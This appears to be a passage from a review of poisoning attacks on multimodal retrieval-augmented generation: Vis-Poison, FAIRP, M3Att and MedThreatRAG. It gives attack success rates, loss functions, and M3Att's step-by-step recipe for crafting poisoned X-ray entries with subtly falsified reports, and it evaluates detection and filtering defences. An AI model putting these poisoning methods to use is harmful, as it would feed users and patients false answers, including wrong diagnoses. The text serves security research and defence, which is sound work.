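COCO and Flickr30k contain everyday scenes, so their photographs may show a similar street but almost never the Bull & Stirrup itself. WebQA's own distractors would be harder for a false picture to outrank. A museum or shop would usually also hold a genuine picture of the object, but the tests appear to leave that picture out, which favours the attacker. A real archive also often stores names with its photographs, and a genuine entry labelled "Bull & Stirrup, Chester" would be hard for an unlabelled false picture to outrank.

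### End-to-end success

With 30,000 images, the attack succeeded from retrieval to answer for between 40.16% and 65.40% of the 1,260 questions. This range covers both systems, both photograph collections, all the captioning models and retrievers, and six generators, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Most of the variation comes from retrieval. With the least favourable captions on COCO, success rates for the six generators ranged from 40.16% to 42.94%. For GPT-5.4 alone, changing the captioning model moved the rate from 40.95% to 56.67%. Switching among these generators would therefore do little to limit the damage.

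The end-to-end rate is close to the product of the rates for the two conditions. With CLIP on COCO, the retriever returned 66.75% of the false pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% when shown the false picture directly. Multiplying the two gives 46.4%, and the lowest end-to-end rate Liang and colleagues report for Claude with a shared-space retriever on COCO is 46.35%. So the pictures that are easy to retrieve seem to be about as convincing as the others. One can also roughly estimate another system's end-to-end rate from its retrieval rate alone, provided that the questions and generators are similar.

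### Which edits mislead

The attack's success depended much more on what the attacker changed than on which generator received the picture. The last column shows how often, on average, the six generators gave the attacker's answer when they received only the false picture.

| Type of edit | Pictures in the full set | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,039 | 86.9% |
| Replacing an object or part | 818 | 83.0% |
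| Sign, label or number in the scene | 342 | 78.6% |
| Surface, such as material or pattern | 330 | 76.3% |
| Person's appearance, pose or action | 162 | 74.0% |
| Shape or size | 508 | 59.2% |
| Background or setting | 221 | 58.7% |
| Count | 821 | 58.0% |
| Position of objects | 175 | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the weaker edits call for spatial or numerical reasoning, which is difficult for generators. That may be right, but the image editor may also have failed to make some of these edits correctly. One edit is meant to change the number of stars on an 1849 coin from odd to even. If the editor draws one star too many and the verifier miscounts, the picture enters the dataset with an odd number of stars, and a generator that counts them correctly looks resistant to the attack. Low attack success on edits that change counts is therefore weak evidence that generators can be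 trusted with counts.

The test uses 140 pictures of each type, so a rare edit such as moving a clock counts as much as a change of colour. Weighting each type by its frequency in the full set raises the average from 69.8% to about 73%.

This method cannot produce some false answers. Of the 1,000 InfoSeek questions used to test it in *FAIRP*, 801 concern facts such as an artwork's author or a building's year of construction, which an edit to the photograph cannot readily change. *FAIRP* also estimates that semantic editing takes several times the resources of its own method, and argues that even a reworded question generally needs a new edit. The last claim is hard to accept for visible facts, because a picture with black downspouts supports the answer "black" however the user phrases the question.

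### Ignorance and override

A generator might give the attacker's answer because it knew no better, or despite knowing the correct one. To separate these cases, Liang and colleagues also asked every question without any picture. Let $p$ be the share of questions for which this closed-book answer is correct. The override rate $O$ is the share of those questions for which the false picture changes the answer to the attacker's. For the remaining questions, where the closed-book answer is wrong, let $M$ be the share that end with the attacker's answer. The overall success rate $S$ with the false picture is then

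$$S=p\,O+(1-p)\,M$$

| Generator | Correct, no picture ($p$) | Correct, genuine picture | Attacker's answer, false picture ($S$) | Override rate ($O$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9% | 87.1% | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 59.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
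| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0% | 82.9% | 68.1% | 62.4% |

False pictures overrode correct closed-book answers in 62.4% of cases on average. Solving the equation for each generator gives an average $M$ of about 77%. Knowing the answer therefore gave a generator little protection, lowering the attacker's chances by about 15 points.

Both rates include some guesswork. For example, one question asks whether a bird's tail is longer or shorter than the rest of its body. A generator with no information about the bird would be right half the time, and the test would count those lucky guesses as knowledge. A wrong guess matches the attacker's answer, so the test blames the picture for an error it did not cause. Lucky guesses should make up more of the correct closed-book answers on hard questions, where only 20.6% of answers were correct, than on easy ones, where 78.1% were. The override rate was indeed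 higher on hard questions, at 69.1% against 60.6%. Asking each question several times in different words, and counting an answer as known only if it stays the same, would give a cleaner measure.

The generators were also roughly following their instructions, which were to answer based on the retrieved picture. The instructions did not include reporting conflicts between the picture and their existing knowledge. Adding that instruction might lower the override rate.

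The earlier *KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025) changed the colour or shape of objects in WebQA images and counted it as an error if a model still gave the original answer. Models did so only about 20% of the time, and the study called them largely robust. Even that 20% may be too high, because human raters found that only 76% of a sample of the edited pictures matched their new labels. Vis-Poison counts answering from a false picture as a successful attack, whereas *KOALA* treats it as correct use of the evidence. A generator that sees one picture cannot pass both tests unless it has some reason to trust or distrust that picture.

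### Forgery detection

Liang and colleagues tested filtering on 180 of the false pictures. TruFor, a forgery detector from 2023, blocked 7 of them (3.89%). Its average score was 0.11, far below the 0.5 threshold for flagging an image.

Detectors of this kind look for local inconsistencies, such as the seam around a pasted object. Many current image-editing tools redraw the whole picture and leave no seam. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases on the same kinds of edit, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the region a detector marked overlapped with the region that actually changed. TruFor averaged 0.75 when the edited region was pasted back into the original photograph and 0.14 when the tool had regenerated the whole picture.

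A detector trained on such edits can still fail on pictures from a different editor. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the chance that a detector scores an edited picture higher than a genuine one, so guessing would give 50%. TruFor as released scored 47.3%. After training on pictures edited with Google's Nano-Banana, it scored 99.1% on new pictures from that editor, but only 41.2% on pictures from another editor, Qwen-Image-Edit.

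A further test showed that the trained detector was mostly recognising the editor's output. Nguyen and colleagues took edited pictures and restored the changed region from the original, which left an authentic scene that had passed through the editor. They also did the reverse, putting only the changed region into an untouched photograph. The detector separated the restored pictures from their originals at 82.4%, and the pictures containing only the edited region at 71.9%. In a real archive, it would probably also flag authentic photographs that somebody had brightened or cleaned up with the same tool.

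### Checking captions and adding pictures

For the text check, GPT-5.4 described each false picture. One model then screened the description for malicious instructions, and another compared it with information on the web. Together they blocked 41 of the 180 pictures (22.78%). The same check often blocked the false texts of PoisonedRAG and *MM-PoisonRAG*, which state their claims openly.

The fact-checker passes any claim it cannot clearly refute, which is sensible for ordinary captions but lenient here, since few web pages discuss details like a pub's downspouts. A system could have the captioning model describe whatever the user's question asks about, then check that description. The false claim would at least get checked, but this would add a web search to every question and would still work only if someone had published the correct answer. The published rates also cover only false pictures,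 and a 22.78% detection rate would be almost worthless if the same check blocked a fifth of genuine ones.

Liang and colleagues found that retrieving three pictures instead of one lowered the attacker's success from 70.6% to 63.1%, averaged over the generators, on 180 questions for which the false picture ranked first. The drop is small compared with that in the "One Pic" study, where retrieving five pages stopped the original attack, because a semantic edit does not depend on being the only image the generator receives. But the additional pictures came from COCO, and could distract the generator without contradicting the false picture.

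A genuine picture of the same object would be a better test, and *KOALA* gives some idea of the outcome. When Carragher and colleagues paired original images with conflicting altered ones, models reported in under 1% of cases that they could not settle the question. They usually gave one of the two answers, apparently at random. Training on such conflicts made models report them, but the trained models also refused to answer many questions about pairs of genuine images. If generators behave the same way after retrieval, a genuine picture beside the false one would reduce the attacker's success to perhaps half, and only if the retriever found the genuine picture.

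### The released pictures as a test set

Liang and colleagues released their code and data. The false pictures should stay useful for longer than stored pixel perturbations, because the attacker did not compute them for a particular retriever or generator. Each false picture started as a genuine one, so testers can put both versions in the same knowledge base and test how a system handles conflicting evidence, which the original experiments do not seem to cover.

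The same model, Gemma 4-31B, verified the pictures and judged whether the generators' answers matched the attacker's. This overlap is less of a concern for the answers, because the judge receives only text and its decisions on 120 answers agreed closely with human ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. It was lower, at 0.73, for 100 judgements of whether a false picture supports the wrong answer. If chance agreement is 50%, Gemma and the human annotators disagreed about 13 or 14 of the 100 pictures. Testers who need reliable results for counts or positions should have people check the pictures for those questions. A second verifier from another model family would show whether the selection favours pictures that are easy for Gemma to interpret.

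Each question is about a single picture, although many of WebQA's image questions need more than one source. Liang and colleagues leave comparisons between several objects to future work.

The success rates also count only pictures that passed the verifier, so they describe an attacker who already has a usable forgery. A later section recalculates them with the failed edits included. The omission matters little to a developer comparing two defences on the same pictures, but it matters more to an operator who wants to know how many of their users' questions an attacker could cause to be answered falsely. Such an operator should also retest every question closed-book rather than rely on the published split into easy and hard questions, because a newer generator will correctly answer some questions that these six could not.

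## Accurate captions, wrong evidence: FAIRP

The attack in *FAIRP* gives the generator irrelevant evidence, whereas Vis-Poison gives it false evidence. The attacker takes photographs unrelated to the user's question and perturbs their pixels until the retriever ranks them highly. The system captions these photographs itself, mostly correctly, and they displace useful entries from the results. A traveller who asks when a church was built might get an answer based on accurately captioned photographs of a cyclist doing a trick, a row of traffic cones and a family playing music. The article that gives the date is still in the knowledge base, but the retriever doesn't pass it to the generator.

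The attacker does not choose a wrong answer for the system to give and cannot write any text, because contributors to the system submit only images and a captioning model writes the accompanying text when an image arrives. Microsoft documents a similar pipeline for Azure AI Search, in which a language model describes each image as it enters the index and the service stores and embeds the description. But that pipeline extracts images from documents along with the surrounding text, so anyone who can add a whole document could also plant false text. The images-only restriction in *FAIRP* therefore fits a photo-upload form better than a document store.

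Automatic captioning is a strong defence against attacks that rely on false text. When the study adapted earlier methods, including PoisonedEye and MM-PoisonRAG, to a system that accepts only images, their average success rate was 2.3%. A copy of the user's photograph could still reach the generator, but with an accurate caption. Images that the attacker had optimised with a malicious text fell in the retrieval ranking once the system replaced that text. The drawback is that the study's captioning prompt forbids the model to infer names, places or dates, which users often want to know.

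### Three terms in the loss

The attacker starts from an unrelated photograph $I_0$ and changes its pixels over 500 steps of gradient descent. The loss combines a retrieval margin, caption preservation and visual appearance. A loss of this kind can be written as

$$L=\max\left(0,\;s_{\text{rival}}-s_{\text{poison}}+m\right)-\lambda_c\log p(c_0\mid I')+\lambda_a\,D(I_0,I')$$

The first term compares the poisoned entry's score with that of a genuine entry competing for the same place, and is zero once the poisoned entry's score is higher by the margin $m$. The loss in the "One Pic" study did not include the competing entry's score. The second term keeps the captioning model likely to generate $c_0$, its caption for the original photograph. The third, $D$, penalises visible differences between the original and the altered image $I'$.

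To rank highly, the image has to make up for its own caption. In a system that adds image and text embeddings, as described earlier, the poisoned entry's score has two parts:

$$s_{\text{poison}}=f_I(I')\cdot\mathbf q+f_T(c_0)\cdot\mathbf q,\qquad \mathbf q=f_I(I_q)+f_T(u_q)$$

The attacker can raise only the first part. In the earlier church example, the genuine entry scored 1.95. If the cyclist's caption contributes 0.57 (0.45 for its similarity to the question and 0.12 for its similarity to the traveller's photograph), the image must contribute more than 1.38 to beat that score. An ordinary picture of a cyclist would contribute about 0.60, and even another photograph of the church only about 1.05. But an image can contribute up to the length of $\mathbf q$, which is $\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$ if the traveller's photograph and question have a cosine similarity of 0.25. A computed image can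 therefore win by matching the photograph and question together more closely than natural pictures do.

The appearance term replaces a fixed pixel budget. The finished images averaged 31.08 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel error. That corresponds to a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255, similar overall to an attack with a budget of 8/255, although single pixels can change by more.

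### The test on InfoSeek

The main experiments used 1,000 InfoSeek questions and a knowledge base of 481,782 entries. The set-up comes from *UniIR*, in which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned InfoSeek into a search task where a retriever is given a photograph and a question and has to find a Wikipedia image with its text. They also trained a retriever, UniIR, on this and other tasks. *FAIRP* tested the retrievers UniIR, SigLIP and CLIP with four generators: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and DeepSeek-VL2. The retriever returned three entries, and the attacker planted three poisoned images.

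In the fixed-question setting, the attacker knows the photograph and the question and makes three images for that pair. In the category-wide setting, the attacker makes three images to cover every question in a category, for a total of 75 images across 25 categories. PoisonedEye also targets whole classes of photographs, but it relies heavily on its planted text.

The table averages results across the four generators and two ways of marking answers, a string-matching rule and a language-model judge. The retriever gave images and text equal weight.

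| Setting and retriever | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question, UniIR | 36.5% | 15.1% | 88.9% |
| Fixed question, SigLIP | 31.8% | 22.1% | 68.4% |
| Fixed question, CLIP | 23.0% | 14.6% | 75.6% |
| Category-wide, UniIR | 38.7% | 31.2% | 66.9% |
| Category-wide, SigLIP | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Category-wide, CLIP | 33.4% | 28.3% | 46.2% |

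An attack succeeds if at least one of the three retrieved entries is poisoned and the answer is wrong. The average success rate was 77.6% for fixed questions and 51.6% for categories. These rates count only questions that the generator got wrong without retrieval and right with a clean knowledge base, which is why average accuracy in the fixed-question setting fell by only 13.2 points.

Under the fixed-question attack, the generators' accuracy averaged 17.2%, almost the same as the 17.4% they achieved without retrieval. On average, the attack therefore removed nearly all the benefit of the knowledge base.

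The category-wide attack did much less damage, lowering average accuracy by 4.7 points. Some of its successes are probably ordinary variation in the answers when the retrieved material changes. With SigLIP, LLaVA and the string-matching rule, the attack succeeded on 67 of 193 eligible questions, but accuracy fell only from 37.3% to 35.3%. Based on the published rates, this test had at most about 740 questions, so the 67 successes were at least 9% of the total. Since accuracy fell by only two points, at least 7% of the questions must have gone from a wrong answer to a right one.

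The marking seems sound enough for these comparisons. In a check of 300 answers against human judgements, the string-matching rule rejected 19 of the 87 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model judge's errors were mostly wrong answers it accepted, 21 out of 213. Average success changed by less than one point in either setting with a second sample of questions.

### One poisoned image or three

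When SigLIP searched by image alone, a single poisoned image reached the top three for every question, but only 22.8% of attacks succeeded under the string-matching rule. With three poisoned images, 95.2% succeeded.

If $P$ poisoned entries take the top places out of $k$, a genuine entry stays in the results only if it originally ranked $k-P$ or better. With $k=3$, one poisoned image pushes out only the third-ranked entry, two leave only the first-ranked entry, and three leave no genuine entries.

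An irrelevant picture does limited harm as long as the right evidence remains beside it. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Back to the Question* with three open vision-language models on five sets of visual questions. They paired each question with one image that contained the answer, then added images that did not. One irrelevant image lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, and five lowered it by 13.3. Solid black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the harm came from what the pictures showed rather than from the longer input.

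Once poisoned entries fill all three places, a high success rate is almost guaranteed. The measure includes only questions that the generator got wrong without retrieval, and giving it three irrelevant entries is nearly the same as giving it none. Turning off the search engine would also produce a success rate close to 100%. The 95.2% is therefore good evidence that the poisoned images displaced the other results, but weak evidence of how persuasive they were.

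An attacker using this method has to plant about as many images as the system retrieves. Planting five images against a system that retrieved five entries substantially raised the success rate. One image was enough against a system that retrieved a single entry with UniIR, where 98.1% of the planted images ranked first. In Vis-Poison, by contrast, one false picture among three was usually enough, because the generator could draw an apparent answer from it.

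### Keeping the caption unchanged

Pulling an image's embedding towards a church can also change the caption a model writes for it. The study measured this with BLIP and CoCa, which can both retrieve and caption images. Without the caption term, one of BLIP's captions changed from someone doing a bike trick to animals on a race track. A person comparing that caption with the picture would notice the mistake.

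Caption retention is the share of altered images whose caption matches the original's character for character. The caption term raised retention from 1.8% to 73.2% with BLIP and from 0.4% to 79.4% with CoCa. It changed attack success only slightly. Success, as scored by the language-model judge, fell from 54.8% to 52.6% with BLIP and rose from 56.3% to 58.1% with CoCa.

This case is hard for the attacker because the same model handles both retrieval and captioning. In the main experiments, which used a different model for each, 67.5% of captions stayed the same even without the caption term, and 89.8% did with it. An exact-match rate of 89.8% is surprisingly high if the captions followed the published prompt, which asks for 75 to 110 words.

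The study suggests that the attack can keep captions intact because retrieval and captioning depend on partly different regions of an image. To test this, it blurred one small square at a time, at 169 positions, and measured how much each blur changed the retrieval score and the likelihood of the original caption. Across 1,000 images, the 34 most sensitive positions for one task overlapped with those for the other by 30.9%, compared with 20.1% expected by chance. For example, a question about a car may depend on one detail of the bodywork, while a caption depends on the whole scene. The attacker can change the regions that matter for retrieval and leave many of those that matter for the caption almost unchanged.

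### Rewording, resizing and other retrievers

Like the earlier attacks, this one usually worked even when the questions were reworded. The study took questions on which the attack had succeeded, reworded each one twice and kept the same poisoned images. On average, 84.4% of the attacks still succeeded.

Searching with several versions of the question and merging the results helped more, at least for UniIR, where the attack's success rate fell from 88.9% to 58.8%. More than 90% of successful attacks on UniIR survived a single rewording, so the benefit seems to come from merging several rankings. With this method, the attack's average success rate across the three retrievers was 60.1%, and accuracy without an attack stayed about the same. It therefore looks like a useful partial defence for a system that can run the extra searches.

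Ordinary image processing did not reliably remove the perturbation. Of 100 successful attacks, 93 still worked after mild JPEG compression, 95 after a slight blur, and 74 after shrinking the images to 90% of their size and enlarging them again.

Changing the retriever was far more effective. When images computed for one retriever were tested against another, poisoned entries reached the top three only 3% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to know which retriever the system uses and have a copy of it. The caption term also requires access to the captioning model, which an attacker would lack if the model were hosted. Lacking that access matters less, because most captions in the main experiments stayed intact without the term.

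An attacker without a copy of the retriever might be able to attack it using only its similarity scores. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image, changed one colour value at a time and kept each change that raised the score for a chosen text. They needed 50,000 queries per image, and most public services would not return scores or allow so many queries. They then added 1,000 of these nearly blank images, one for each of 1,000 kinds of object, to 1.28 million photographs. When they searched for a kind of object by name, the nearly blank image made for it came first 32.1% of the time. The images transferred poorly, even between two versions of CLIP, and compression or resizing easily made them ineffective.

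The poisoned images in *FAIRP* transferred much better to new questions than to new retrievers. The study added images made for InfoSeek to a WebQA collection, where the questions are text only. When the retriever compared questions with images alone, poisoned entries reached the top three for 85–99% of questions, depending on the retriever. When captions counted equally, that fell to 18–27%, and attack success was at most 13.6%. The images probably transferred because the attack had moved them closer to text questions in general, making them similar to the hubs that Zhang and colleagues built. Genuine captions match a question well enough to outrank such images. A possible warning sign for operators is the same image, such as a picture of traffic cones, repeatedly appearing in answers about unrelated subjects.

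InfoSeek, the only main dataset, favors this attack. Chen and colleagues estimated that 95.6% of its questions require specific knowledge, compared with 29.2% for OK-VQA, so a generator that loses its evidence will often not know enough to answer. Losing the evidence would do less harm on easier questions, or with a newer generator that knows more of the answers.

### What a caption check can catch

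Most poisoned entries in *FAIRP* have text that describes their image, so a person or an independent model checking whether captions match images would correctly pass them. Such a check could catch the minority whose captions the perturbation had made false.

A check based on embedding similarity might not catch even those. In the worked example, an image that reached the maximum score would have a cosine of $0.57/1.58\approx0.36$ with its own caption about a cyclist, slightly above the average CLIP cosine of 0.34 that Gupta and colleagues found between genuine photographs and their captions. The image's embedding now points partly towards text embeddings, which resemble one another whatever their subject. Edemacu and Shokri, whose false captions evaded the same kind of check, propose comparing several retrievers and filtering out entries they disagree on. The 3% transfer rate suggests that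 this would work well against images computed for a single retriever, though an attacker who knew about the filter could optimise against all the retrievers.

A more direct test checks whether an entry is relevant to the question. A model that reads the traveller's question beside a caption about a cyclist should easily reject the entry. The study recommends checks of this kind but did not test a reranker or a relevance filter.

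Telling the generator to ignore irrelevant pictures would probably not be enough. When Huynh and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL which image mattered, it recovered only 18% of the accuracy it had lost to five irrelevant images. Removing the other images after the model had picked the right one fully restored its accuracy.

Discarding irrelevant entries helps only if useful ones replace them. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a nearly blank image outranked 500 chest X-rays, and the system passed only that image to a vision-language model. The model correctly replied that the image had no diagnostic content, but it could not check the finding it had been asked about. In *FAIRP* the genuine entries remain in the knowledge base, and three poisoned images push each of them down by at most three places. A system that retrieves twenty entries, discards the irrelevant ones and passes on the best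 three should recover most of what it lost. An attacker with access to the filter could add it to the attack's loss function, but the altered image would then have to make a model classify an entry captioned as a cyclist doing a trick as being about a church.

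## Poisoned medical images and reports: M3Att and MedThreatRAG

A relevance check can filter out little in a collection of chest X-rays, because almost every entry is relevant to a question about a chest X-ray. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with M3Att, an attack that requires no advance knowledge of users' questions. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier attack, MedThreatRAG, in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*.

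### Similar images, plausible errors

In the systems these studies examine, a doctor submits a patient's X-ray, the retriever finds similar X-rays from other patients, and the generator uses their reports to answer. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy from a few standard angles, so their embeddings lie close together, which both helps and hinders an attacker. If the images had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another, an image at their centre would have an average cosine of about 0.975 with them, by the formula used earlier for PoisonedEye. That is closer than a typical genuine image, but a large collection probably contains some genuine images that are closer still to any given query.

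Reports are also easy to falsify because they follow a template and describe findings by degree. Changing a few words can alter the diagnosis while the report still reads normally. A false photograph of the boathouse could be caught by comparing it with a second one, but each report is about a different patient, so a false report doesn't contradict the true ones.

### How M3Att makes an entry

The retriever compares images only, so the report has no influence on the ranking. The attacker starts with a sample of images from the same source as the knowledge base and proceeds in three steps:

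1. Sort the sample into 40 clusters by embedding. For each cluster $c$, average the 50 images nearest the centre to get a target embedding $\mu_c$.
2. From a separate pool of genuine images with reports, pick those closest to each target. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each and keep the most promising.
3. Run 500 more steps on that image $x$ to increase $\cos(f(x),\mu_c)$, where $f$ is the image encoder, with a pixel budget of 16/255.

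This gives 40 poisoned images, each built to match a common type of X-ray or tissue slide. Computing them takes about three hours.

The paired report carries the misinformation. GPT-5 rewrites the original report to make a finding sound more or less serious, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or change the urgency of follow-up. It keeps the style and makes the conclusions agree with the altered findings. Yang and colleagues chose subtle changes because generators trained on medical text often reject or correct blatant errors. The attack did less harm when they altered only the image or only the report.

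M3Att assumes less than an attack on a known question, but the attacker still needs many images and access to the encoder. The attack uses 50 images for each of 40 clusters, or up to 2,000 in total, which an outsider might struggle to get from a hospital. Public X-rays could be used instead, though they may not match the hospital's own. The black-box version estimates gradients by scoring slightly altered copies of an image, which seems to conflict with the study's statement that the attacker cannot see the retriever's outputs. If the encoder is public, the attacker can compute the scores locally but, as in *FAIRP*, has to know which encoder the system uses.

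### How often the poisoned entries came up

Yang and colleagues used five public datasets. IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays with reports, and CRC100k, MHIST and PCam contain small images of tissue. The retrievers were CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP, and the generators were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med.

The 40 poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each knowledge base, so random ranking would have put one first for less than 1% of queries. On IU-XRay with CLIP, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.6% of queries, and at least one reached the top five for 75.9%. When poisoned entries made up 8% of the collection, nearly every search returned at least one.

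### The loss in diagnosis and report quality

The answer tests used only the top-ranked entry. The table gives GPT-5's results with SigLIP. Scores for questions and tissue classification are adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Report scores are the share of reports that a panel of language models judged factually consistent with the original. The last column covers only queries for which a poisoned entry ranked first.

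| Task | No retrieval | Clean knowledge base | Poisoned knowledge base | Poisoned entry first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 87.4 |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 50.0 |
| Multiple choice, IU-XRay | 84.4 | 97.2 | 93.0 | 76.3 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 44.4 |
| Reports, IU-XRay | 61.1 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 69.4 |
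| Reports, MIMIC-CXR | 33.3 | 54.9 | 49.0 | 27.8 |
| Tissue type, CRC100k | 45.4 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 0.0 |
| Tissue type, MHIST | 31.4 | 67.0 | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Tissue type, PCam | 13.1 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

Across all the tests, the attack lowered scores by an average of 8.78%. The adjustment doubles every difference on yes/no questions, so the fall from 77.8 to 71.7 on MIMIC-CXR is a fall in ordinary accuracy from 88.9% to 85.9%. Even after the attack, GPT-5 did better with retrieval than without it on every row except multiple choice on MIMIC-CXR. But for patients whose X-rays matched a poisoned entry, it usually did worse than with no retrieval.

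The scores for the poisoned knowledge base seem to be calculated from the columns on either side. If $C$ is the score with a clean knowledge base, $F$ the score when a poisoned entry ranks first, and $h$ the share of queries for which one does, the expected score is

$$A=(1-h)\,C+h\,F$$

Setting $h$ to about 20% reproduces almost exactly all 20 published IU-XRay scores with SigLIP (five generators on four measures). The same calculation gives about 22% for MIMIC-CXR, 31% for MHIST and 9% for CRC100k and PCam. This is a sensible estimate of the damage when a system reads one entry, but it assumes that the queries the attack reaches are no harder than the rest. It does not apply to systems that read five entries, where a poisoned report would usually appear beside genuine ones.

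The report tests were apparently small. With SigLIP and a clean knowledge base, the published rates match whole-number counts out of 105 judgements for IU-XRay and 51 for MIMIC-CXR. If three models judged each report, the tests used only 35 and 17 reports, and a single MIMIC-CXR report could shift the rate by almost six points. The judging looks reasonable, since the panel's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of two medically trained volunteers on 100 reports. The multiple-choice results also call for caution, because *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) found that reversing the order of the options could shift a medical model's score by up to 20 points, far more than most of the losses here.

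### Filters that let most entries through

Yang and colleagues tried seven filters on IU-XRay with CLIP. The table shows how often at least one poisoned entry still reached the results.

| Filter | What it removes | First place | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
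| Anomaly detection | Results unlike the other top results | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| High-score cut-off | Suspiciously close matches | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Low-score cut-off | Weak matches | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |
| Image clustering | Near-duplicate images and outliers | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | Repetitive or unusual reports | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image–text consistency | Pairs with dissimilar embeddings | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |

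Most of these results follow from how the attack works. GPT-5 writes fluent reports, so perplexity does little to expose them. The images are among the most typical X-rays in the collection, so an outlier detector has little basis for flagging them. The exception is the consistency check, which cut the top-five rate by 18 points, although the study describes the rates under its three pre-filters as largely unchanged. The check may work because the attack moves each image's embedding away from its starting point, while the report stays close to the original. The published results do not show how many genuine entries the check also discards.

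People may be better at spotting false reports than the study suggests. Yang and colleagues asked two medical PhD candidates to find the poisoned reports among 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reports they caught with the share of flagged reports that were poisoned, fell from 0.49 with 20 poisoned reports to 0.09 with two. But F1 falls as poisoned reports become rarer, even if the reader's skill stays the same. A reader who always caught 80% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 17% of the genuine ones would score 0.48 and 0.09. The candidates also seem to have judged the text alone, while a radiologist with the X-ray could check the report against it.

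### MedThreatRAG and its semi-open knowledge base

Zuo and colleagues simulate a knowledge base that accepts periodic updates from users or automatic feeds. The attacker cannot see the existing entries but can submit new pairs of images and reports. There are three ways to make them. The text attack writes false reports, largely by reversing whether a finding is present. The image attack generates synthetic X-rays and optimises them towards many questions together, much like the global attack in *MM-PoisonRAG*. The third, cross-modal conflict injection, pairs an image with a report that contradicts it. It optimises the pair so that

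$$L=\lambda_1\cos\left(f_I(I),f_T(T)\right)+\lambda_2\log P(\text{false answer}\mid Q,I,T)$$

is as large as possible. The first term makes the image $I$ and the report $T$ look consistent to a filter that compares embeddings, and the second makes the false answer to question $Q$ more likely. The attacker therefore needs a set of likely questions, which M3Att does not.

The tests planted far more entries than M3Att, at poisoning rates of 15% and 35%. These are the F1 scores at the higher rate:

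| Knowledge base | LLaVA-Med, IU-XRay | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU-XRay | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 88.4 | 53.6 | 75.5 |
| Clean | 79.0 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 86.0 |
| False text | 53.7 | 86.3 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| False images | 67.2 | 84.2 | 64.1 | 76.5 |
| Mixed | 51.4 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

The largest loss, the 27.66 points reported in the abstract, is for LLaVA-Med on IU-XRay. False text alone accounts for most of it. Zuo and colleagues conclude that conflict injection does the most damage, but the results have no separate row for it. The label "mixed" could equally mean a combination of false text and false images.

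The IU-XRay figures for LLaVA-Med also have a problem. In all eight published rows, recall (the share of true findings that the model reports) is exactly 1.2 times precision (the share of its reported findings that are true). This would mean the model reported the same number of findings in every condition, even as its accuracy fell by 15 points. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce that pattern, so the study is better evidence that such attacks are feasible than of how much harm they do.

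### Text steers, images confuse

A benchmark without retrieval shows more clearly what text and images each contribute. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) gave ten models 240 chest X-rays, each with either reliable or misleading context, such as a preliminary note or an earlier X-ray. They counted how often a model changed an answer it had got right from the image alone.

Misleading notes overturned 78.1% of correct answers, compared with 13.3% for accurate notes. A misleading X-ray from another patient overturned 35.7%, but the patient's own earlier X-ray overturned 29.2%, so most of the effect came from adding any second image. When misleading text changed an answer, the model switched to the suggested answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. This supports M3Att's design, in which the image only has to get the report retrieved and the report's text misleads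 the model. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) likewise found that text could override what an X-ray showed.

However, the models got only 8.3–35.8% of answers right when choosing among twelve labels from the image alone. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any added context would change. In a small trial, misleading text changed fewer of GPT-5.5's answers when the prompt warned it about possible conflicts.

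An attacker can also alter the patient's X-ray instead of the reports. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to 100 normal X-rays in *Medusa*, using substitute models to compute the changes. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the systems wrongly reported pneumonia for 57–98% of the X-rays, depending on the retriever and generator. The set-up made this easier, because half of the 2,000 reports in the knowledge base already described pneumonia. A patient or doctor might alter an image to support a fraudulent insurance claim, for example.

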